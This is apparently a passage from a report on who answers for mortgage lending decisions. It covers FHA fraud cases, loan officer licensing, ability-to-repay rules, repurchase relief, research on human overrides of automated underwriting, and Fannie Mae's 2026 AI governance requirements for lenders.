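Flagstar's arrangement was much like the Hustle, with less qualified staff doing an underwriter's job under pressure to work fast. The legal difference was that Flagstar had signed false statements to the government about who had reviewed each file, while Countrywide had made a general promise about quality and then kept quiet. On an FHA loan that the automated system rated "accept", a lender made no promise about reviewing the borrower's credit, but it could still be liable for certifying false data.

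In 2016 a jury in Houston found Allied, a mortgage lender, and its chief executive, Jim Hodge, liable under the False Claims Act. Allied had made FHA loans at branches that HUD had not approved and submitted them under the identification numbers of approved branches. The jury also found that Allied had underwritten loans recklessly. The judgment, which included triple damages plus penalties, came to about $296 million, and an appeals court upheld it in 2019.

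### Licenses and commissions

Congress had already begun to regulate individual loan officers. The SAFE Act of July 2008 requires those at mortgage companies to hold a state license. To get one, they must take at least 20 hours of classes, pass a test and undergo a criminal background check. Loan officers at banks only have to register. Each officer receives a permanent identification number, so one who loses a license for dishonesty in one state can no longer quietly start again in another.

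Since 2014, lenders have also had to put the loan officer's name and ID number on the main loan documents, so there is a record of who sold the loan even if the borrower's credit was evaluated only by computer.

A licensed loan officer answers to regulators for honesty and competence, but does not owe anyone money merely because a loan fails. The people who approve loans, such as underwriters and processors, generally need no license if they work for a lender under supervision and don't take applications or negotiate terms. The Hustle's processors, who only checked and cleared files, would not have needed one.

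In 2011, a Federal Reserve rule barred lenders from basing a loan officer's commission on the terms of the loan. Congress had written a similar ban into the Dodd-Frank Act, its 2010 overhaul of financial regulation. A lender can no longer pay an officer more for charging a higher interest rate or adding a penalty for early repayment, which Countrywide's sales staff said their company had done.

The rules still allow a commission that is a fixed percentage of the loan amount, so an officer can earn as much on a risky loan as on a safe one. Employers may, but need not, reward officers for accurate files or for loans that perform well over many years. The rules gave officers less reason to steer borrowers into expensive loans, but did not make officers answerable for bad approvals. They would not have stopped the Hustle's bonuses, because those depended on speed and volume rather than on loan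 terms.

### The duty to check that a borrower can repay

The Dodd-Frank Act also made lenders answerable to borrowers for the decision to lend. Under a rule that took effect in January 2014, a lender must make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay, based on verified income, debts and other facts. If the lender fails to do so, the borrower can sue for damages within three years. After that, a borrower facing foreclosure can still use the violation to reduce the debt, even if the lender has sold the loan.

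Most lenders wanted more certainty than the word "reasonable" gave them, so the rule created a category of safer loans called qualified mortgages. A lender that makes one at an ordinary interest rate is conclusively presumed to have met its duty. If the rate is high, the borrower can still try to prove otherwise. The general version capped the borrower's debt-to-income ratio at 43 percent, which would have brought back the kind of fixed limit that automated underwriting had replaced.

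A temporary exception kept that limit from applying to much of the market. A loan with a ratio above 43 percent could still count as a qualified mortgage if it was eligible for purchase by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac and met other conditions on fees and loan features. Lenders could use a valid recommendation from Desktop Underwriter or Loan Prospector to show that a loan was eligible.

Suppose a household earned $4,000 a month and a new loan would bring its monthly debt payments to $1,800, or 45 percent of its income. If an underwriter approved the loan by hand for a bank to keep, the bank might have to persuade a court years later that its judgment had been reasonable. If Desktop Underwriter approved the same loan as eligible for Fannie Mae, the bank normally had legal protection, provided that it had entered accurate data and met the system's conditions. Before the exception, the software's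 decision had mainly settled matters between the lender and the investor, but now it also affected what the borrower could claim.

The lender was therefore responsible for its own judgment on loans outside the protected category, and mostly for data and documents on loans inside it. Neither company was accountable to the borrower for how its formula weighed a debt-to-income ratio of 45 percent. Regulators later replaced the 43 percent limit with a test based on the loan's price. The new test became mandatory in October 2022, when the exception ended.

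### Promises that expire

Lenders complained that they could be forced to buy back a loan many years after selling it. Goodman and Zhu (2016), in *Reps and Warrants*, called this risk a "hidden contributor" to the difficulty of getting a mortgage after the crisis. Some lenders protected themselves by requiring higher credit scores than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. A rule meant to punish careless lending could therefore also lead other lenders to refuse borrowers whom the automated systems would have accepted.

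The regulator responded by putting a time limit on some of the promises, on terms set out in FHFA-OIG's *FHFA's Representation and Warranty Framework* (2014). For most loans sold from January 2013, the lender was no longer responsible for the credit underwriting once the borrower had made 36 monthly payments on time, or 12 for certain refinanced loans. From July 2014, the lender could still get this relief if the borrower had been up to 30 days late no more than twice during the 36 months, and could also get it as soon as a loan passed a quality review.

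A lender's liability for an underwriter's judgment, such as being too generous in approving a ratio of 38.5 percent, could end after three years. The reasoning is that a borrower who pays for three years and then defaults has probably suffered some later misfortune. But misstatements, misrepresentations and omissions, such as a false income figure, remained grounds for repurchase for the life of the loan, as did violations of the law.

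The change also made Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do more of the work of checking loans. They had mostly waited for a loan to default before looking for mistakes, but now they had to review a sample of loans within about 30 to 120 days of purchase. If they missed an underwriting mistake, they could lose the right to return the loan to the lender.

FHFA-OIG criticized the regulator for introducing the system before either company had the software to run it. It also questioned the choice of 36 months, which the regulator had clearly done little to test. The regulator relied on a Fannie Mae analysis that considered only 36 months, although Freddie Mac had found that loans with 48 months of clean payments were significantly less likely to have defects that justified repurchase. More than $1.1 trillion of loans were sold in 2013 alone, so even a small misjudgment could be costly. HousingWire's *Incomplete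 OIG report overstates the risks of FHFA sunset plan* argued from more recent data that the danger was smaller than the audit suggested. Neither the volume of loans nor the newer data settles whether 36 months was the best choice.

Later reforms also relieved lenders of responsibility for some data once Fannie Mae's tools had confirmed them. Fannie Mae advertises that validating a borrower's income, employment and assets and the home's value reduces the risk of repurchase by 64 percent. Part of that reduction comes from the relief itself, because Fannie Mae has given up some of its grounds for making lenders buy back such loans. Borrowers whose records are easy to confirm may also have simpler finances, which would lower the risk even without validation.

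The actuarial firm Milliman similarly reports that lenders have to buy back fewer loans when Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac waives the appraisal, but that these borrowers must meet stricter credit standards and a loan without an appraisal cannot have a defective one. Milliman also reports that Fannie Mae has extended lenders' relief to cover some debts that borrowers failed to disclose, which had been a risk for lenders even when they asked the right questions.

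Repurchases are now rare. Milliman (2026) estimates that lenders will eventually have to buy back only 0.168 percent of the latest group of loans sold to Fannie Mae, or about one in 600. In a random sample of loans that Fannie Mae bought in early 2025, the most common serious defect was a false claim that the borrower would live in the home.

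## How much do people still decide in mortgage lending?

An underwriter at the lender still makes the final decision on most American mortgage applications, but usually reaches the same answer as the software. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's two-thirds share of 2023 loans covers only Desktop Underwriter and Loan Product Advisor (formerly Loan Prospector). Bhutta and colleagues found that nearly 90 percent of applications for ordinary 30-year fixed-rate loans in 2018 and 2019 went through one of these systems or the FHA's scorecard, TOTAL. Even among loans that lenders kept on their own books until at least the end of the year, 77 percent had gone through a system.

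### How often lenders overrule the system

As in the 1990s, a lender can refuse a loan that the system recommends or approve one that it doesn't. The lender may refuse because it can't verify the borrower's income, the appraisal comes in low, or the loan breaks one of the lender's additional rules, called overlays.

Bhutta and colleagues compared the two sets of decisions, using confidential federal data on nearly 9 million applications. Lenders denied 10 percent of them. The systems withheld a favorable recommendation from 6 percent, and the lender and the system disagreed on 9 percent. These rounded figures imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 applications:

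| | Lender approved | Lender denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended approval | 875 | 65 | 940 |
| System did not recommend approval | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Lenders therefore denied about 7 percent of the applicants whom the systems had recommended. They approved about 40 percent of those the systems had not recommended, though because of rounding the true figure could be from a third to a half. In the 1990s, HUD and Freddie Mac had presented human review as a second chance for applicants the software did not accept. Lenders still gave some applicants that chance, but they overruled the systems more than twice as often to deny a loan as to approve one.

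Some of these disagreements involved little judgment. If a pay stub showed a lower income than the applicant stated, the lender and the system may have evaluated different income figures. The data also leave out anything a loan officer did before the file reached the system, such as advising the borrower to pay off a credit card.

### Rules that lenders add

Much of the remaining discretion seems to belong to companies rather than individual underwriters. Bhutta and colleagues estimated how likely each of the 100 largest lenders was to deny a white applicant, after accounting for credit score, debts, down payment and the automated system's recommendation. The strictest third of lenders were about 13 percentage points more likely to deny a comparable white applicant than the most lenient third.

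Strict lenders did not attract visibly riskier applicants, and the automated underwriting systems rated their applicants about as well as anyone else's. Lenders that were strict with white applicants were also strict with Black applicants, as one would expect if the cause was company policy. Lenders may add their own rules because they fear repurchase demands and lawsuits. They can still have these fears after a system returns an "accept", since they remain responsible for the data.

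The added rules seem to screen out some real risk. Among the 48 lenders whose FHA and VA loans the researchers could track, the stricter lenders had fewer borrowers fall 60 days behind in the first year, even after allowing for credit scores, debts and down payments. But the government bears most of the credit risk on these loans, so the extra strictness may not be entirely justified.

The same data show that unequal treatment has declined since the Boston study. Lenders denied Black applicants 9 percentage points more often than white applicants. The gap was 4.3 points among applicants with the same system recommendation, and 2 points after the researchers also adjusted for all their other data. The 1996 version of the Boston study found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants after similar adjustments.

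Discrimination may explain only part of those 2 points. The systems do not consider race, yet they recommended approval 1.5 points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded facts. This suggests that the applicants differed in ways the researchers could not observe, such as their savings. The most lenient lenders also had almost no unexplained gap. Bhutta and colleagues still put the unexplained gap for minority applicants at 1 to 2 points in the version published in 2025.

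Researchers disagree about whether removing loan officers makes lending fairer. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarizes an earlier study in which in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this research did not account for credit scores. In their data, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger at online "fintech" lenders than elsewhere. Their evidence is stronger on this point because they accounted for credit scores, which differed a lot between the groups.

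### Loan officers and the end of the month

Loan officers can't approve most mortgages, but they can choose how much work to put into each application. If an underwriter questions an applicant's income, the officer can help the applicant find another document that day or leave the file for next week.

*Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026) looked for the effects of this effort in applications from 2018 to 2022. Applications arrived evenly through the month, but about half of all loans closed in its last week. The researchers compared Black and white applicants with similar finances and the same system recommendation, allowing for differences between lenders, counties and months. In the first week of the month, Black applicants were 2.4 percentage points less likely to be approved, equivalent to a difference of about 25 points in credit score. By the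 last week, the gap had fallen to about zero.

Giacoletti and colleagues think that officers' sales targets explain much of this narrowing. One sample contract requires an officer to make at least three loans, or $600,000 of loans, every month. An officer who is short of the target near the end of the month has a strong reason to get a difficult application approved. Consistent with this, the gap narrowed more for officers under more pressure. It narrowed by an extra 0.5 to 1 point for officers who had made fewer loans than most of their colleagues the month before, and it also narrowed more at lenders where low-volume officers tended to lose their jobs.

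Borrowers have their own reasons to close late in the month, including owing less interest in advance, a median saving of about $460. But Black borrowers did not respond to this saving more strongly than others, and the gap also narrowed on refinancing, where nobody has to time a move. The researchers estimate that borrowers' preferences explain less than half of the change.

Timing is a more serious problem for this interpretation. The data record when a loan closed, not when an underwriter approved it. Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 Black applicants and denies 20. If it sends out the denials evenly through the month but paperwork delays push many of the closings into the last week, the approval rate will look low at first and high at the end, even if no officer's extra effort changed any outcome.

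Such delays are common. In a national survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were 7 percentage points, or about 35 percent, more likely than others to report a delayed closing. They were also more likely to have had to redo paperwork or correct errors in their credit records. The officers under pressure in the study may simply have hurried to close loans that would have gone through anyway. The study is therefore good evidence that officers affect when loans close, but weaker evidence that they affect who gets a loan.

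The estimated gap has also shrunk as the work has developed. In *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2021) had put it at 3.5 to 5 percent and attributed it to officers' subjectivity.

### Does it matter which officer handles the file?

Giacoletti and colleagues also found that the applicant's recorded characteristics, together with the place and date, explained 29 percent of the variation in approvals. Adding the lender's identity raised this to 34 percent, and adding the loan officer's identity instead raised it to 39 percent. Each officer works under a company's rules, so about half of the officer's apparent contribution may come from the lender.

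After these adjustments, officers' approval rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, even though officers don't make the final decision. Part of this variation must be chance. If each officer handled ten applications, each with an 80 percent chance of approval, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 points. Officers also attract different customers, for example through the real estate agents they know.

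Comparing similar borrowers who worked with different officers gives better evidence. *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders* (Frame, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that disparities in access to credit were much smaller when minority borrowers worked with minority loan officers. These borrowers also had lower default rates, so the officers do not seem to have reduced the disparities by pushing bad loans through. An officer who communicates well with a borrower may get a more complete application, which would help even if the underwriter judged applications the same way.

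Bhutta and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. Lenders often cited incomplete applications or unverifiable information as reasons for the denials that the researchers could not otherwise explain. Loan counselors at the small lender in HUD's case study may have influenced outcomes in the same way.

### What a local officer knows

Lenders can now hire loan officers far from their customers, in places where wages are lower. UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Lenders Needlessly Deny Tens of Thousands of Mortgage Applications* describes a 2026 paper by Erica Jiang, Yeonjoon Lee and Quinn Maingi on how this affects borrowers. They matched millions of applications from 2018 and 2019 to the loan officer's location, and counted officers as local if they worked in the borrower's county.

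| | Local officer | Remote officer | Estimated gain in approvals from a local officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials, home purchase | 3.6% | 5.6% | 0.64 points |
| Denials, refinancing | 11.5% | 16.5% | 2.86 points |

The estimated gains are smaller than the raw gaps, presumably because local and remote officers deal with different borrowers. The gains still add up to about 70,000 home-purchase approvals and nearly 200,000 refinancings over the two years.

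Local officers' loans defaulted about as often as other officers' loans, or slightly less. Standard measures such as credit scores also explained less about which applicants local officers approved, which suggests that they used other information. For example, if a large employer in the area prefers contractors to salaried staff, a remote officer may think a contractor's income is risky, while a local one knows that the work is steady.

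The benefit of local underwriting was probably greatest for borrowers who looked risky on paper. The researchers' model implies that up to 15 percent of subprime borrowers seeking to refinance deserve approval but look too risky by the numbers. Local underwriting prevents about half of the resulting mistaken refusals and also avoids some loans that are more likely to fail. These figures depend on the model's assumptions.

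The study identified where the loan officer worked, but at most lenders an underwriter makes the decision. The officer therefore has to pass on what they know to the underwriter, for example through a letter from the employer showing that it has renewed the applicant's contract every year. A remote officer could submit the same letter, but might not know to ask for it.

### When the software became more lenient

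More lenient software can also prevent mistaken refusals. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied Fannie Mae's removal of undisclosed restrictions from Desktop Underwriter in July 2017. Fannie Mae had added the restrictions for some applicants because lenders' data on income and debts had become unreliable before the 2008 crisis. Under the restrictions, only about half of the applications with debt-to-income ratios above 45 percent received a favorable recommendation. Afterward, these applications received one about as often as the rest.

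Rahman compared counties where lenders relied heavily on Desktop Underwriter with counties where they used it less. The results imply that approvals rose by 5 percentage points in a county where lenders relied on it entirely. Loans above the 45 percent level were no more likely than other loans to become delinquent within two years. Gao, Yi and Zhang likewise found that relying more on algorithms for risky borrowers expanded credit with little change in default.

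These findings are compatible with the benefits of local officers. A lender can wrongly refuse a borrower because its software is too strict or because its staff don't understand the borrower's job. Human involvement also doesn't always help with risky loans, as the car-lending experiment showed.

Rahman's results also indirectly measure what loan officers contribute. The change to the software raised approvals less in counties with more loan officers per applicant, and more in counties where a larger share of lenders took applications without any human involvement. Officers may already have been helping good applicants get around the old restrictions by collecting more evidence or helping with manual underwriting. This evidence is only suggestive, because counties with many loan officers could differ in other ways.

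Loan officers therefore seem to influence decisions mainly through how hard they work on a file and how well they present it. They can also argue for an exception, but an underwriter normally has to grant it, under rules set by managers. This influence can matter a great deal to a borrower with a borderline application. Researchers inferred it from who got a loan and when, since none of the studies observed officers at work.

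### A minimum score for underwriters but not for software

In one respect, Fannie Mae now allows its software more flexibility than it allows underwriters. Until November 2025, Desktop Underwriter required a credit score of at least 620, the figure Freddie Mac gave underwriters in 1995 as a cue to look more carefully. Fannie Mae dropped this requirement for new applications from November 16. The *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) explain that the system would instead apply "a minimum credit risk standard" based on its own assessment of the borrower's credit record. Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

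Bill Pulte, who heads the companies' regulator, called the change a "big deal for consumers" but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", according to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. Both could be true, because a borrower with a score of 610 can now have the whole application assessed instead of being refused automatically, but a poor credit record still counts against them.

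Loans that people underwrite by hand still have minimum credit scores, and Fannie Mae announced in November 2026 that it would revise its minimums from February 2027. An underwriter may therefore be unable to approve a loan for sale to Fannie Mae if the borrower's score is low, even if the rest of the file is excellent, while the software could accept the same borrower. In the 1990s, some in the industry expected the opposite, with computers applying clear rules and people handling the gray areas.

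Fannie Mae sets the standard in both cases, and the lender is still responsible for the accuracy of the facts, apart from exceptions such as the relief for undisclosed debts in Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025). Suppose the household earning $4,000 a month takes on a $400-a-month loan just before closing without telling the lender, raising its debt-to-income ratio from 33.5 to 43.5 percent. Fannie Mae will not make the lender buy the mortgage back because of that debt if Desktop Underwriter has granted the new relief and the lender has met its conditions.

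The relief does not cover hidden mortgage debts. Lenders must still count any new debt they discover before closing and obey the law on borrowers' ability to repay.

### Who answers for AI tools

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have also begun to set rules for lenders' own use of AI. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), issued in April, covers AI used in making or servicing loans for the company. Lenders must have written policies on developing and using these tools, and someone must own the policies and review them at least once a year. If Fannie Mae asks, a lender must disclose the types of AI it uses, their purposes and the safeguards in place.

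Fannie Mae's AI requirements took effect on August 6, and it updated its letter in October. Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* notes that the requirements build on rules Freddie Mac had already issued. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* points out that the rules now affect whether lenders can sell their loans, which gives lenders a strong reason to comply.

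The April letter makes the lender responsible for AI, including AI that its vendors and subcontractors use. The person who owns the policies must keep them up to date, but the letter does not make that person answerable for a particular loan. It also does not require a human to review each decision that involves AI. A lender could therefore meet these requirements without any employee feeling personally responsible for a given approval.

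The letter does not apply directly to mortgage brokers, although they often deal with the borrower and collect the documents. Chrisman Commentary (2026) predicts that wholesale lenders will pass the requirements on through their contracts, requiring brokers to disclose their AI tools and keep borrowers' information out of unapproved ones. Lenders did the same with quality control, gradually demanding more documents from brokers because they needed to know more about what brokers were doing.

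Software companies are now selling AI for the checks that earlier systems left to people. Mortgage News Daily's *Non-Agency U/W, Borrower Retention, AI Governance Tools; Conventional News* includes an interview with Pavan Agarwal of AngelAi about automating the whole process, from reviewing documents and calculating income to approving loans. It also includes an advertisement for Indecomm's AuditGenius, which checks loan files against investors' and lenders' rules. The program shows the page that supports each finding, and human auditors stay "in control, confirming findings instead of redoing them".

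Indecomm, which sells the tool, says it cut the company's own pre-closing reviews from as much as two hours to about 15 minutes. That claim doesn't show how many lenders use such tools or how many errors the shorter reviews miss. Auditors might save time because the program spares them tedious searches through the file, or because they accept whatever it reports without checking. A lender could find out which by planting mistakes in sample files, including some that the program misses, and counting how many its auditors catch.
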